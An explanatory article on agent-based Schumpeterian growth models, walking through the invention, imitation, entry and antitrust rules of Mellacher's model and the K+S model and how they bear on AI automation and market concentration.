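# Agent-based Schumpeterian growth models of AI automation and market concentration: how they work, how they are calibrated and how robust they are

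## Economies simulated from competing, innovating firms

Agent-based Schumpeterian growth models are computer simulations of an economy in which individual firms innovate, copy one another, win or lose customers, and sometimes go out of business. Growth in these models comes from innovations that displace older products, techniques and firms, a process that the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter (1883–1950) called creative destruction. Economists have long used the models to study how technical change affects output, jobs and inequality. More recently, they have begun using them to study how automation, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, will affect wages and competition between firms.

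*Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance* (Axtell and Farmer, 2025) reviews the uses of agent-based models across both fields. An agent is a piece of software that represents one firm, worker, household or bank. It has its own data, such as a firm's productivity or a household's savings, and follows explicit rules. A rule can be as loose as "look for a better outcome" or as exact as "cut the price by 5% whenever unsold stock passes a certain level". The modeller usually writes no equation linking national output or total employment to what individual firms do. Instead, the program applies the agents' rules round after round and adds up the results. In equilibrium models, which are more common in economics, the economist solves for a state in which everyone's plans are consistent with everyone else's.

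Chance also affects the results, for instance by determining whether a firm's research succeeds in a given quarter. The computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always reproduces the same history. As Axtell and Farmer point out, a single run therefore proves only that these starting conditions and rules are sufficient to produce this outcome. To get more general results, modellers run the simulation many times with different seeds and report the average and the spread.

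### One simulated quarter

The model in *Growth, Inequality and Declining Business Dynamism* (Mellacher, 2023) is a good running example because it is small enough to follow step by step and its equations, parameter values and code are all public. Patrick Mellacher, an economist at the University of Graz, built it to explain why inequality and market concentration have risen in the United States since about 1980. The simulated economy contains no AI, though Mellacher used a neural network to fit four of the model's parameters.

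The simulation starts with 10,000 workers and 100 entrepreneurs. Entrepreneurs own the firms, sometimes several each, and every firm makes the good of a single industry. One period is a quarter of a year.

The model begins each quarter by updating technological opportunities. Mellacher represents the products that could exist as a grid in which each cell is a potential industry. The grid starts at two cells by two, with one cell in use. Each quarter, each side has a 0.8% chance of growing, which adds a whole row of cells, so later advances tend to open up more new industries at once than early ones. Firms have no effect on the grid, because Mellacher treats basic research as coming from outside the economy.

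Next, entrepreneurs with enough savings to hire at least one worker can try to open an unused cell, which succeeds 1% of the time, or try to copy a firm in an industry where they own nothing yet. They choose the option with the larger expected profit.

Existing firms then plan their output. Each one extends the trends in its industry's past sales and its rivals' past production to the current quarter, and works out the quantity that would earn it the most if that forecast held. This is Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and their total output determines the price. Each firm plans for the workers it needs for production plus 2% more for research, but hires only as many as last quarter's revenue can pay for.

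Each production worker makes an amount of goods equal to the firm's labour productivity. Half of the researchers look for a better technique and the other half try to copy the best one in the industry. Each group is more likely to succeed the more researchers it has, and copying is less likely to succeed the further the firm lags behind the leader. A firm that already leads has all its researchers look for a better technique.

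Firms pay wages, and the owners receive the difference between last quarter's revenue and this quarter's wage bill. Workers spend everything they earn. Entrepreneurs save 20% of their funds to found firms later and spend the rest. Households divide their spending according to each industry's attractiveness, which the program draws at random when the industry is created. A new industry therefore takes spending away from all the older ones, a simple form of creative destruction.

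After the firms calculate their profits, the government can split a firm whose market share exceeds about 15%. It can do this between the simulated years 1940 and 1980, but not afterwards. The program then records the quarter's statistics and starts the next quarter.

Mellacher's sequence has no separate step for bankruptcy. A firm that sells little can afford few workers the next quarter, and an entrepreneur whose last firm fails becomes a worker.

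With so many random draws, runs with identical parameters can produce quite different economies. Mellacher's baseline ends in the simulated year 2018 with 112 industries on average, but the standard deviation across runs is 43.

### Schumpeter's two accounts and the models that followed

Schumpeter gave two accounts of innovation. The first, in *The Theory of Economic Development* (1912), centres on entrepreneurs, who introduce new products or methods and disrupt existing firms. By *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) he was emphasising large corporations, which competition forces to keep spending on research. The economist Christopher Freeman later named the two accounts Mark I and Mark II.

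Modellers have often treated innovation by entrepreneurs and innovation by established firms as alternatives, each suited to a different kind of industry. Mellacher combines them in one economy, where entrepreneurs create industries and the research staff of established firms then improve them. The model is motivated by the information technology industry, which had famous founders in its early years and salaried research departments later. Mellacher also ran the model with each kind of innovation alone. When entrepreneurs save but firms do no research, new industries keep appearing and draw spending away from the first one. When firms do research but entrepreneurs save nothing, no new firms appear and output grows exponentially, with occasional recessions because innovation is random and firms' growth forecasts are sometimes wrong.

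Formal models of this kind go back to Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. The economists Silverberg and Verspagen credit their work of the 1960s and 1970s with making Schumpeter's concepts operational, and Windrum, in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, dates the whole simulation tradition to their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Firms in Nelson and Winter's theory rely on past experience and search for alternatives to what they already do, rather than calculating the best possible course. Technical change happens in two random steps. The first determines whether the search finds anything, and the second determines how good the find is. The market then selects among the firms. When Nelson and Winter simulated Schumpeterian competition, the industry usually ended up with winners and losers.

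Dosi, Fagiolo and Roventini (2010), in *Schumpeter meeting Keynes*, added demand. Keynes had argued that an economy can produce less than it is able to because people spend too little, a problem that a model of a single industry cannot represent. In their model, known as K+S, one group of firms invents and builds machines and another buys them to make consumer goods. Wages are both a cost to employers and the income that workers spend. A labour-saving machine cuts its buyer's costs, but if many firms install it at once, they may all lose customers. Dosi and colleagues found that demand and innovation reinforce each other, both in short-run fluctuations and in long-run growth.

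K+S also handles firm failure differently from Mellacher's model. Near the end of every period, firms with almost no market share or with negative net liquid assets leave, and in many versions one new firm replaces each of them. This simplification keeps the number of firms constant, which is convenient for studying business cycles but less suited to studying whether new firms can still enter the market.

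Later versions of K+S add banks and a central bank, workers who search for jobs under different labour-market rules, and new industries. Dosi and Roventini (2025) present the family in *Agent-based Macroeconomics*. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* (2026) is a sensitivity analysis of the family, including a version whose firms switch between forecasting rules. Herbert Dawid, Michael Neugart and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed Eurace@Unibi, one of the best-known large models from other groups. A 2018 survey by Dawid and Domenico Delli Gatti covered eight families of such models.

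Mellacher's model is deliberately smaller than any of these. It takes its research rule from the 2010 K+S paper, changes the rule for copying, and leaves out banks, debt and most of the detail of the labour market. This makes its results easier to explain, but the model can't be used to study anything that depends on credit.

### Concentration, markups and the ten facts

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold an industry's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: square each firm's market share and add up the squares. Two firms with 50% each give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Ten firms with 10% each give ten times 0.01, or 0.10. A monopoly scores 1. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index can rise while the number of firms stays the same. If one of the ten firms holds 55% and the other nine hold 5% each, the index is 0.325. (Competition authorities usually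 square percentages, which makes their figures 10,000 times as large.)

A markup is the amount by which price exceeds cost, as a fraction of cost. A firm that spends 100 and sells the result for 125 has a markup of 25%. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to wages. In Mellacher's model, the markup determines the labour share, because wages are the only cost and all revenue becomes either wages or profit. An economy-wide markup of 25% means a labour share of 100/125, or 80%, and a profit share of 20%. Where firms also pay for machines, the markup alone does not determine the labour share, because income can move from workers to the owners of machines without changing the markup.

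The productivity frontier is the highest labour productivity that any firm in an industry has reached. Mellacher measures how far behind the other firms, the laggards, are by dividing their average productivity by the leader's and subtracting the result from one. If the leader makes 2 units per worker and the laggards average 1.5, the gap is 0.25.

These quantities matter because of a list. Akcigit and Ates (2021), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, collected ten trends in the American economy since about 1980:

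1. Markets have become more concentrated.
2. Average markups are higher.
3. Average profits are higher.
4. Labour's share of output is lower.
5. Rising concentration and a falling labour share go together.
6. The productivity gap between frontier firms and laggards is wider.
7. Fewer new firms enter.
8. Young firms account for less economic activity.
9. Job reallocation, meaning the creation of jobs in some firms and their loss in others, is slower.
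10. Firms' growth rates differ less from one another.

A model that reproduces all ten has passed fewer than ten independent tests. In Mellacher's model, higher markups, higher profits and a lower labour share amount to one result. Firm entry, the productivity gap and the spread of growth rates follow less automatically from the other results.

Akcigit and Ates suspect that much of the list may have a single cause, a slower spread of knowledge from the leading firms to the rest, which makes it harder for laggards to catch up by copying. Mellacher compares that explanation with a political one, the weakening of antitrust enforcement around 1980.

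### The questions about AI

Economists use these models to study whether AI automation lowers labour's share of income and whether it entrenches leading firms.

Machines that take over tasks reduce the need for workers, but they also make production cheaper, and a firm that sells more as a result may hire more people for the remaining tasks or for new ones. Whether employment rises or falls depends on which effect is larger. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI agents able to run whole business processes will speed up an existing shift of income from labour to capital.

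AI could plausibly favour either large firms or new entrants. A large firm can run more agents than a small one, automate more of its own work and innovate on a scale that smaller rivals cannot match. But if capable agents are cheap and available to everyone, a start-up can do what used to take a large staff, which makes entry easier. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as having both effects at once, as earlier technologies often did.

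Dawid and Neugart (2022), in *Effects of technological change and automation on industry structure and (wage-)inequality*, addressed both questions in one agent-based model. Firms in their simulated industry assign each task either to a worker or to a machine. The effects of automation differed depending on whether new firms could enter the industry, which is a reason to study the labour share and market structure together. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, examined which taxes can reach the income that AI generates and found that the answer depends on whether a country owns the automation or imports it.

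The results of these simulations depend on their parameter values. Calibration is the choice of those values, whether by hand, from outside data, or by fitting the simulation's output to observed figures. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the results change when the values or the model's rules change. Validation tests whether the model represents the real economy well enough for its intended use.

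Before applying Mellacher's model to AI, an economist must also decide what AI changes in it. They could assume that AI raises the odds that research succeeds, or that it makes a leader's technique easier to copy, because the model already has parameters for both. Automating production tasks would require new equations, because the model has no machines that could take over a worker's job.

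## How a firm invents and imitates

The research step of Mellacher's model consists of six short equations, which a reader can work through on a calculator with the published parameter values. An existing firm in the model can raise its labour productivity only by inventing a better technique or copying a rival's, so growth and the gap between leading and lagging firms both originate in this step.

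### The chance of inventing

Mellacher's firms hire researchers equal to 2% of their production workers, a ratio called the R&D propensity. A firm with 100 workers therefore has about 98 in production and 1.96 in research (100 × 0.02 ÷ 1.02). Only half of the researchers work on invention, so the firm has 0.98 of an inventor. The equations allow fractions of a person. Anyone who reruns the public program, written in NetLogo, a language for agent-based models, should check that it does too, because rounding down would leave this firm with no inventor.

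Each firm employs researchers in a fixed proportion to its production workers, whether it is a monopolist or one of fifty rivals. Mellacher adapted this rule from Dosi and colleagues, who defended a fixed propensity to do research with evidence that research intensity differs mainly between sectors. Research in Mellacher's model therefore rises and falls only with employment. Firms in a concentrated industry hold back output, so they hire fewer production workers and fewer researchers. Mellacher uses this to explain why growth was faster in single-industry simulations that started with more firms.

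The number of inventors sets the chance of success:

probability of inventing = 1 − exp(−0.3 × inventors)

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and 0.3 is the invention capability. One inventor succeeds in 26% of quarters, two in 45% and ten in 95%. The formula gives the chance of at least one idea in a quarter if each inventor has ideas at random moments, 0.3 per quarter on average. A second idea in the same quarter is wasted, so each additional inventor adds less than the one before.

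With 0.98 researchers looking for inventions, the 100-worker firm succeeds in inventing in 25.5% of quarters. If it led its industry, all 1.96 of its researchers would look for inventions, and it would succeed in 44.5% of quarters. A leader therefore invents about 1.7 times as often as a laggard with the same number of workers, only because they divide their researchers differently. Mellacher cites evidence that real leaders and laggards divide their effort in roughly this way.

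### Growth from a draw with a mean of zero

A firm that succeeds at this stage has only found a different technique. The program draws the proportional change in productivity from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, sigma, of 0.0115. About two-thirds of draws fall between −1.15% and +1.15%, and half of all draws would lower the firm's productivity.

The firm throws those away. It knows how productive the new technique would be before using it, pays nothing to find out, and switches only if the change is positive. This rule turns a draw that is worth nothing on average into a source of steady growth. The average positive draw is sigma × √(2/π), or 0.92%. Since the other half of the draws count as zero, the average gain per draw is half of that:

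average gain per draw = sigma ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × sigma ≈ 0.46%

Multiplying by the 25.5% chance of getting a draw gives an average gain of about 0.12% a quarter, or just under 0.5% a year. In a run of the program, this gain would come in occasional jumps. In about one quarter out of eight, the firm adopts an improvement, typically worth a little under 1%, and in the other seven its own inventing changes nothing.

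Sigma works like a growth rate, although it looks like a measure of risk, because doubling it always doubles the average gain per draw. Doubling the R&D propensity has a weaker effect, which shrinks as firms get larger. It raises the 100-worker firm's chance of inventing from 25.5% to 43.8%, but a laggard with 1,000 workers already succeeds in almost 95% of quarters, so it gains little. Mellacher fitted sigma and three other parameters to US data on growth and inequality.

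*Growth, Concentration and Inequality in a Unified Schumpeter Mark I + II model* (Mellacher, 2021) used an earlier version of the model, which had the same invention equations, a different sigma of 0.025 and an R&D propensity of 0.05. With those values, the 100-worker firm would gain 0.51% a quarter, more than four times as much as in the later version. Raising sigma in the earlier version increased growth, concentration and inequality. The labour share fell, but real wages rose because the extra growth outweighed the smaller share.

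Since a firm gets at most one draw a quarter, its own inventions can raise its productivity by at most 0.46% a quarter on average, about 1.8% a year, however many researchers it employs. In Mellacher's baseline, productivity after 1980 grows by 0.54% a quarter. The difference has to come from copying, and perhaps from less productive firms losing sales to more productive ones.

Copying can add to growth because it spreads the best of several firms' draws. Suppose two firms start a quarter equally productive and each gets one draw. The better result, counted as zero if both draws are bad, averages a 0.78% gain. With ten such firms, the best result averages 1.77%. If the other firms can then copy the winner, the whole industry improves by more, on average, than a firm would with only its own draw. In the model, firms copy the best technique of the previous quarter, so the industry would grow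 somewhat more slowly than these figures imply.

Mellacher's list of steps puts production before research, but the production equation uses a firm's productivity after research, so the order is ambiguous. The 2021 list puts research first. Producing first would delay the use of a new technique by one quarter, which should not affect long-run growth.

### Copying and the distance penalty

The formula for copying has the same shape as the one for inventing, with one extra term:

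probability of copying = 1 − exp(−0.3 × copiers ÷ (1 + 150.4 × gap))

The 0.3 is the imitation capability, which has the same value as the invention capability. The gap is the highest productivity in the industry in the previous quarter minus the firm's own, and 150.4 is the imitation distance penalty. A firm that succeeds adopts the best technique of the previous quarter, however far behind it was. The same formula, with different values, applies to entrepreneurs who try to enter an industry by copying.

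Suppose the industry leader has a productivity of 1 and the 100-worker firm has 0.95. The gap is 0.05, so the divisor is 1 + 150.4 × 0.05, about 8.5. The firm's chance of copying is 3.4% a quarter, compared with 25.5% without the penalty.

If the whole industry becomes ten times as productive, the leader has 10 and the follower 9.5. The follower is still 5% behind, but the gap is now 0.5, the divisor is 76 and the chance of copying is 0.4%. Mellacher measures distance in units of output per worker, so the same percentage gap counts as a larger distance as the economy grows. Invention draws are percentages of the firm's current productivity, so their proportional effect does not depend on how productive the industry already is.

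This difference can determine whether a follower catches up or falls further behind. Suppose two firms have 100 workers each and one is 5% less productive. The leader gains about 0.20% a quarter from its inventions. When the leader's productivity is 1, the follower gains 0.12% from inventing and roughly another 0.18% from copying, which gives it a 3.4% chance of a 5.3% jump. Its total gain of 0.30% exceeds the leader's, so on average it catches up. When the leader's productivity is 10, copying adds only 0.02%, so the follower gains 0.14% in total and falls further behind. For firms of this size, the follower stops catching up on average once the leader's productivity reaches about 2.2.

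So in an industry whose firms stay the same size, Mellacher's equation makes catching up harder over time. This is partly deliberate, because Mellacher wants young industries to be easy to copy and mature ones to be hard. He gives mobile operating systems as an example of a mature market that is almost impossible to enter. But dividing the gap by the leader's productivity would make a 5% lag always carry the same penalty. A widening gap between leaders and laggards would then be stronger evidence for a mechanism in the economy, because the formula itself would no longer tend to widen it.

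The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of productivity. A penalty of 150.4 assumes that productivity starts at 1. If it started at 100, a penalty of 1.504 would give identical results. This may help to explain why, in the earlier version, Mellacher tried penalties of only 0, 0.1 and 0.5 and still got the rise in concentration with the two positive values. A penalty of 0.5 has almost no effect while productivity is near 1. Once productivity has grown a thousandfold, a 5% lag is a gap of 50 units, and even a small penalty has a large effect. At 1% growth a quarter, about what one draw a quarter produces with the 2021 sigma, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 brings the same effect forward by about 160 quarters. Mellacher reported that the choice between 0.1 and 0.5 made no qualitative difference.

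The evidence supports the penalty only loosely. Mellacher cites Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, who found that knowledge spills over more easily between technologically close firms. But they measured closeness by the fields in which firms patent, and two firms in the same field can differ greatly in productivity. Mellacher also offers the penalty as a stand-in for barriers that have little to do with knowledge, such as network effects. Rivals of the social network X copied most of its functions and still failed to attract its users. The productivity gap is at best a rough proxy for such barriers.

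The penalty also has a large effect on growth. When Mellacher removed it and changed nothing else, productivity growth after 1980 roughly doubled, from 0.54% to 1.12% a quarter. Mellacher rightly warns against reading the levels in that run as realistic, but the comparison shows that the growth sigma produces depends on the penalty. The fitted sigma gives plausible growth only because the penalty keeps most firms from copying one another's best draws.

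The printed formula can also give a negative probability. A firm whose invention takes it past last quarter's leader has a negative gap, and if it is more than 0.0066 ahead, the divisor turns negative, which makes the probability negative. This does not affect the simulated economy, because such a firm would reject the older technique anyway, but anyone rewriting the model in another language should handle this case separately.

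### Why headcount matters

Both formulas use the number of people doing R&D, so a large firm invents and copies more often than a small one with the same R&D propensity. The table gives quarterly figures for a firm that is 5% behind its leader.

| Workers | Chance of inventing | Average gain from inventing | Chance of copying, leader's productivity 1 | Chance of copying, leader's productivity 10 |
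|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 0.12% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 0.43% | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.46% | 96.8% | 32.0% |

A firm with 1,000 workers improves its productivity through invention almost four times as fast as one with 100, and more than thirty times as fast as one with 10. The advantage compounds because higher productivity brings more sales, which pay for more workers, including more researchers. The advantage of size fades once a firm is large enough to invent nearly every quarter. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 workers adds hardly anything to invention, though it still helps a great deal with copying.

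The ceiling also means that several medium-sized firms together invent more than one large firm does. Ten laggards with 100 workers each make about 2.5 draws a quarter in total, while a leader with 1,000 workers makes at most one. Whether the industry benefits depends on how easily the ten can copy one another.

This also makes growth depend on how many workers the modeller chooses to simulate, which is a drawback because each simulated worker stands for many real ones and the theory doesn't fix how many. An economy with ten times as many workers in the same number of firms would innovate faster, unless the modeller also cut the two capabilities to a tenth. In the 2021 version, Mellacher ran the model with more workers and found that output per person was higher but concentration settled at nearly the same level.

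The workforce also grows by 0.44% a quarter during each run, from 10,000 to about 1.3 million by the simulated year 2018. The average baseline run has 112 industries, or roughly 12,000 workers per industry by then, so a firm with a tenth of its industry's workers would employ about 1,200 people and would invent in nearly every quarter. At that point, extra research staff barely increase the inventions of firms of that size, and sigma and the number of competing firms matter more.

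As firms grow, their extra researchers also offset some of the rising penalty on copying. Between the simulated years 1820 and 2018, the workforce grows about 35-fold and output per person about 32-fold. If every firm grew in line with the workforce, the extra researchers would roughly cancel the effect of the larger absolute gaps, and a 5% lag would be about as hard to close in 2018 as in 1820. But the number of industries grows too, and each new one takes some of the workers. How hard copying becomes for a typical firm therefore depends on the equation, how fast new industries appear and how many firms survive in each.

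One of Mellacher's explanations holds only for firms above a certain size. In the 2021 version, raising the invention capability lowered concentration and inequality. Mellacher's explanation was that a higher capability reduces how much one more inventor adds to the chance of inventing, which favours small firms. One more inventor adds about 0.3 × exp(−0.3 × inventors) to the probability, and raising the capability from 0.3 reduces this amount only if the firm already has more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or 3.3, inventors. With the 2021 R&D propensity, a laggard needs about 140 workers to have that many. Among smaller firms, raising the capability at first widens the gap between a bigger firm's chance of inventing and a smaller one's. The simulated result may well hold even though the explanation covers only part of the industry.

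### The K+S research rule

Most of these mechanisms come from the K+S model of Dosi and colleagues, in which the researchers work for the firms that make machines. Each machine maker spends 4% of its previous sales on research and splits the money equally between invention and imitation. The chance of success has the same exponential form, with the same capability of 0.3, but the printed equation uses research spending where Mellacher uses a number of people. Dosi and colleagues explain that the money hires researchers at the market wage. If someone rebuilding the model didn't divide spending by the wage, rising pay alone would push the chance of success towards 100%.

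In the K+S model, a machine maker that succeeds at innovation makes two random draws, one for the change in the productivity of the machine it sells and one for the change in its own productivity in building that machine. Both come from a symmetrical, hump-shaped Beta distribution bounded at −15% and +15%, with a standard deviation of 5.7%. Mellacher's draws come from a normal distribution, which has no limits, but its standard deviation is about a fifth as large, at 1.15%, so a draw above 5% occurs only about seven times in a million. Large productivity changes are therefore far more common in the K+S model.

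Firms in the two models also reject different inventions. Mellacher's firms keep any technique that raises labour productivity. A K+S machine maker picks the technique with the lowest sum of the machine's price and three times the buyer's unit cost of production, because its customers want a machine to pay for itself within three periods. Suppose the wage is 1, both productivities are 1 and the maker adds its usual 4% markup. The sum is then 1.04 + 3 = 4.04. An invention that makes the machine 10% more productive for its buyer, but makes the maker 10% less productive in building it, lowers the sum to about 1.156 + 2.727 = 3.883, so the maker adopts it even though its own labour productivity falls. If the two changes are swapped, the sum rises to about 4.28 and the maker rejects the invention.

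In the K+S model of Dosi and colleagues, a firm's technological distance from its competitors affects which of them it copies but not its chance of imitating successfully. A machine maker far behind the leader succeeds as often as one close behind with the same budget. A firm that succeeds copies one competitor, and in the program it is more likely to choose one with similar technology. The firm ignores the copied technique if its own is at least as good. A laggard in K+S therefore tends to catch up in small steps, while a laggard in Mellacher's model catches up with the leader in a single jump, possibly after a very long wait.

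| | Dosi and colleagues, K+S | Mellacher, 2021 version | Mellacher, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 4% of previous sales | 5% of production staff | 2% of production staff |
| Productivity draw | Beta, within ±15%, standard deviation 5.7% | Normal, standard deviation 2.5% | Normal, standard deviation 1.15% |
| Effect of distance | Changes whom a firm copies | Lowers the chance of copying (penalty 0, 0.1 or 0.5) | Lowers the chance of copying (penalty 150.4) |

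Mellacher tested a rule that is closer to K+S. Each firm tried to copy the competitor just above it in the productivity ranking instead of the leader. All ten facts about declining business dynamism still appeared, which is evidence that the choice of target does not drive the results. However, the penalty in this test still depended on the absolute gap, so the test does not show what a penalty based on percentages would do.

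The two models differ greatly in how much copying matters for growth. When Dosi and colleagues switched imitation off and moved the whole research budget to invention, average growth stayed at 2.54% per period, unemployment barely moved and output fluctuated a little less, which surprised them. One likely reason is that knowledge also spreads in K+S through new machine makers, which replace failed ones and start with a technology drawn as a fraction of the best in the industry. When they changed how productive these newcomers were on average, growth ranged from 1.83% to 3.76%.

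Mellacher ran a similar experiment in 2021, letting firms invent but not copy. Every scenario ended with a single firm in each industry, even though entrepreneurs could still enter by copying. Dosi and colleagues reported growth, output fluctuations and unemployment for their experiment but not concentration, so removing imitation may also have concentrated sales in K+S without slowing growth.

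## How entry and competition produce concentration

A better technique changes the structure of an industry only if it brings its owner more sales. In Mellacher's model, each firm decides every quarter how much to produce, and that decision determines its sales.

### From productivity to market share

The price in an industry is what households spend on it divided by its total output, so how much a firm should make depends on its rivals' output, which it has to forecast. It takes its rivals' combined output in every quarter since the industry began, fits a trend of constant percentage growth by least-squares regression, and extends the trend to the current quarter. It forecasts the industry's total sales in the same way. Then it plans its output:

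planned output = √(D × Q × a) − Q

D is forecast household spending on the industry, Q is the forecast output of the firm's rivals, and a is the firm's productivity. A firm that makes q units earns q × D ÷ (q + Q) in revenue and pays q ÷ a in wages, because the wage is 1. The formula gives the q that maximises profit, at which one more unit would add as much to wages as to revenue.

Suppose the firm expects households to spend 100 and rivals to make 80 units, and its productivity is 1. It plans 9.4 units, which would give it 10.6% of the market at a price of 1.12. If its productivity were 5% higher, it would plan 11.7 units, or 23% more. If its productivity stayed at 1 but it mistakenly expected rivals to make 84 units instead of 80, it would plan 19% less.

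When forecasts are correct, the markup over production wages depends only on market share:

markup = share ÷ (1 − share)

A firm with 10% of the market has a markup of 11%, and one with 25% has a markup of 33%. The same relation determines how much a productivity lead raises a firm's share, and the effect is larger in industries with more firms. Suppose one firm has a productivity of 1 and all the others have 0.95. With two firms, the leader gets 51% of sales. With ten, it gets 14%, while each of the others gets 9.5%. With fifty, it gets 6.8%, and the others get 1.9% each. The price with fifty firms is 1.07, so a firm with a productivity below about 0.93 could not cover its wages. Competition among many firms therefore drives out less productive firms that would survive in a duopoly.

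Mellacher tested the forecasting rule in an economy with one industry, no innovation and no population growth. Output converged on the Nash equilibrium, the state in which no firm could gain by changing only its own output, but it did so slowly when there were many firms. With innovation, the equilibrium keeps changing. The regression also weights every past quarter equally, so in an old industry the forecasts adjust slowly to a sudden break in the trend.

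### A ceiling on profit

The output formula fails for a monopolist. Households spend the same sum on the industry whatever the price, so a firm without rivals would earn the most by making almost nothing and charging a very high price. Mellacher therefore adds a second rule, under which a firm that expects its profit to exceed 33.2% of its wage bill hires enough extra workers to bring the expected rate down to 33.2%. The justification is that a dominant firm would want to keep profits low enough to deter entrants.

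The number comes from fitting the model to data, and it strongly affects the labour share. With researchers' wages included, a firm reaches the ceiling at a market share of about 26%, beyond which a larger share no longer raises its profit rate. In this model, most of the fall in the labour share that concentration can cause has therefore happened by the time an industry is down to four firms. For example, in an industry of equally productive firms with steady sales, going from ten firms to four raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 0.10 to 0.25 and lowers the labour share from 92% to about 77%. Going from four firms to one raises the index from 0.25 to 1 but lowers the labour share only to 75%.

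The text and the printed equation differ on when the ceiling applies, so anyone rebuilding the model would need to check the program. The text applies it only to firms that expect a profit above the target. In the equation, every firm hires either the workforce it needs for its planned output or last quarter's revenue divided by 1.332, whichever is larger. Read literally, the equation would also make a hopelessly unproductive firm shrink gradually instead of closing, by about 25% a quarter if it had just broken even.

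### Founding an industry or copying a firm

Entrepreneurs compare the expected profit of two ways of starting a firm. For a new industry, the calculation is:

expected profit = 0.01 × (expected spending on the industry − wage bill)

The 0.01 is the chance of success. The entrepreneur assumes that the new industry will attract as much spending as an average one, and plans a wage bill that would yield the target profit rate of 33.2%, or as much of it as their savings can cover. For an existing industry, the calculation is:

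expected profit = chance of copying × (last quarter's spending on the industry − wage bill)

The chance of copying resembles the one for established firms, with the same distance penalty, but an entrepreneur counts as a single researcher with ten times the usual capability:

chance of copying = 1 − exp(−3 ÷ (1 + 150.4 × (leader's productivity − 1)))

The 1 subtracted from the leader's productivity is the productivity at the start of the simulation. An established firm's distance from the leader depends on its own current technique, which improves over time. An entrant always starts with the original technique, even if it enters in the simulated year 2018 and its owner already runs advanced firms in other industries.

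The table shows the effect on an industry that starts with a productivity of 1. The last column assumes that the leader improves by 0.54% a quarter, the average productivity growth after 1980 in the baseline.

| Leader's productivity | Chance of copying, per attempt | Average wait for one entrepreneur who tries every quarter | Age of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 quarter | new |
| 1.1 | 17% | 1.5 years | 4 years |
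| 1.5 | 3.9% | 6.5 years | 19 years |
| 3 | 1.0% | 25 years | 51 years |
| 10 | 0.2% | 113 years | 106 years |

These are chances per attempt, and the simulation starts with 100 entrepreneurs who may try. If all 100 tried to enter the same industry when its leader had reached 10, about one a year would succeed. But attempts spread out as the number of industries grows. With 100 entrepreneurs divided evenly among 50 industries, an industry would gain an entrant about every three years if its leader were at 1.5, and about every 56 years if its leader were at 10. Entry by copying continues in mature industries, but it becomes too rare to constrain the incumbents.

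Policy can do little about this, because the formula depends only on the leader's productivity and fixed parameters. An antitrust authority can divide the firms already in an industry, but it can't make the industry easier to enter. A policy that speeds up the leader's growth would shut outsiders out sooner.

As printed, the calculation for copying treats the whole industry's spending as the entrant's revenue. This is correct for a new industry, whose founder starts as a monopolist, but it greatly overstates revenue in an existing one, where the entrant has to share the market. Suppose ten equal firms share an industry of average size. An entrant who copied their technique would plan to take about 5% of sales and would earn a profit of roughly 0.2% of the industry's spending. An entrepreneur with ample savings who tried to found an industry would have an expected profit of about 0.25% of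 the same sum, even after allowing for the 99% chance of failure. With realistic revenue, such an entrepreneur would rather found an industry than make a copy that was certain to succeed. With the printed formula, copying looks better until the leader's productivity reaches somewhere between 3 and 9, depending on the entrepreneur's savings.

The printed formula also undermines the reason for the profit ceiling. If entrants count all of an industry's spending as their own revenue, a dominant firm can't deter them by producing more, because entry looks just as profitable. The public program would show whether the simulation uses this formula. The formula matters because the number of industries in the economy depends on whether entrepreneurs copy existing products or found new industries. When Mellacher made copying easier by removing the distance penalty, the average number of industries in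 the final quarter fell from 112 to 37, because entrepreneurs often found it more profitable to enter existing industries.

A successful entrant can at first hire only as many workers as its founder's savings allow, and after that only as many as the previous quarter's revenue can pay for. A firm with a profit rate of 10% can therefore expand by at most 10% a quarter. It needs at least six years to grow from 10 workers to 100, and by then the industry's leader will have advanced further.

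### The rule that splits large firms

While antitrust policy is active, a firm with more than 15% of its industry's sales risks being split in two. The risk rises with every quarter that it stays above the limit:

chance of a split = 1 − 0.8^(number of quarters above the limit)

This gives a 20% chance of a split in the first quarter, 36% in the second, 49% in the third and 59% in the fourth. A firm that stays above the limit has an 89% chance of being split within a year. The new firm gets the same technique and half of the old firm's funds. Both firms also discard their records of the industry's past and start forecasting afresh from the previous quarter.

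A limit of 15% means an industry needs at least seven firms. When every firm complies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't exceed 0.145. A firm at the limit earns a profit of about 15% of its wage bill, compared with 33% at the ceiling, so profits could more than double if the rule were lifted.

Splitting a leader with 1,000 workers also speeds up research, because a firm gets at most one draw a quarter. The two halves, both at the frontier, together make about 1.9 draws a quarter, and each can then copy the other's improvements across a small technological distance.

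The rule's end in 1980 bears on the ten facts because it coincides with the start of the period of declining dynamism. If the program counts the split-off halves as new firms, ending the rule would by itself lower the measured rate of firm entry, even if entrepreneurs succeeded just as often.

### Market shares that carry over

Dosi and colleagues' K+S model has no Cournot competition. Each maker of consumer goods sets a price by adding a markup to its costs, and its market share grows or shrinks depending on how competitive it is compared with the industry average:

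new share = old share × (1 + a constant × relative competitiveness)

A firm is more competitive if its price is low and it left few customers unserved. Under the market-share equation, more competitive firms gain share, much as fitter species spread under natural selection. A firm whose share grows 2% each period takes 35 periods to double it, however good its technique is.

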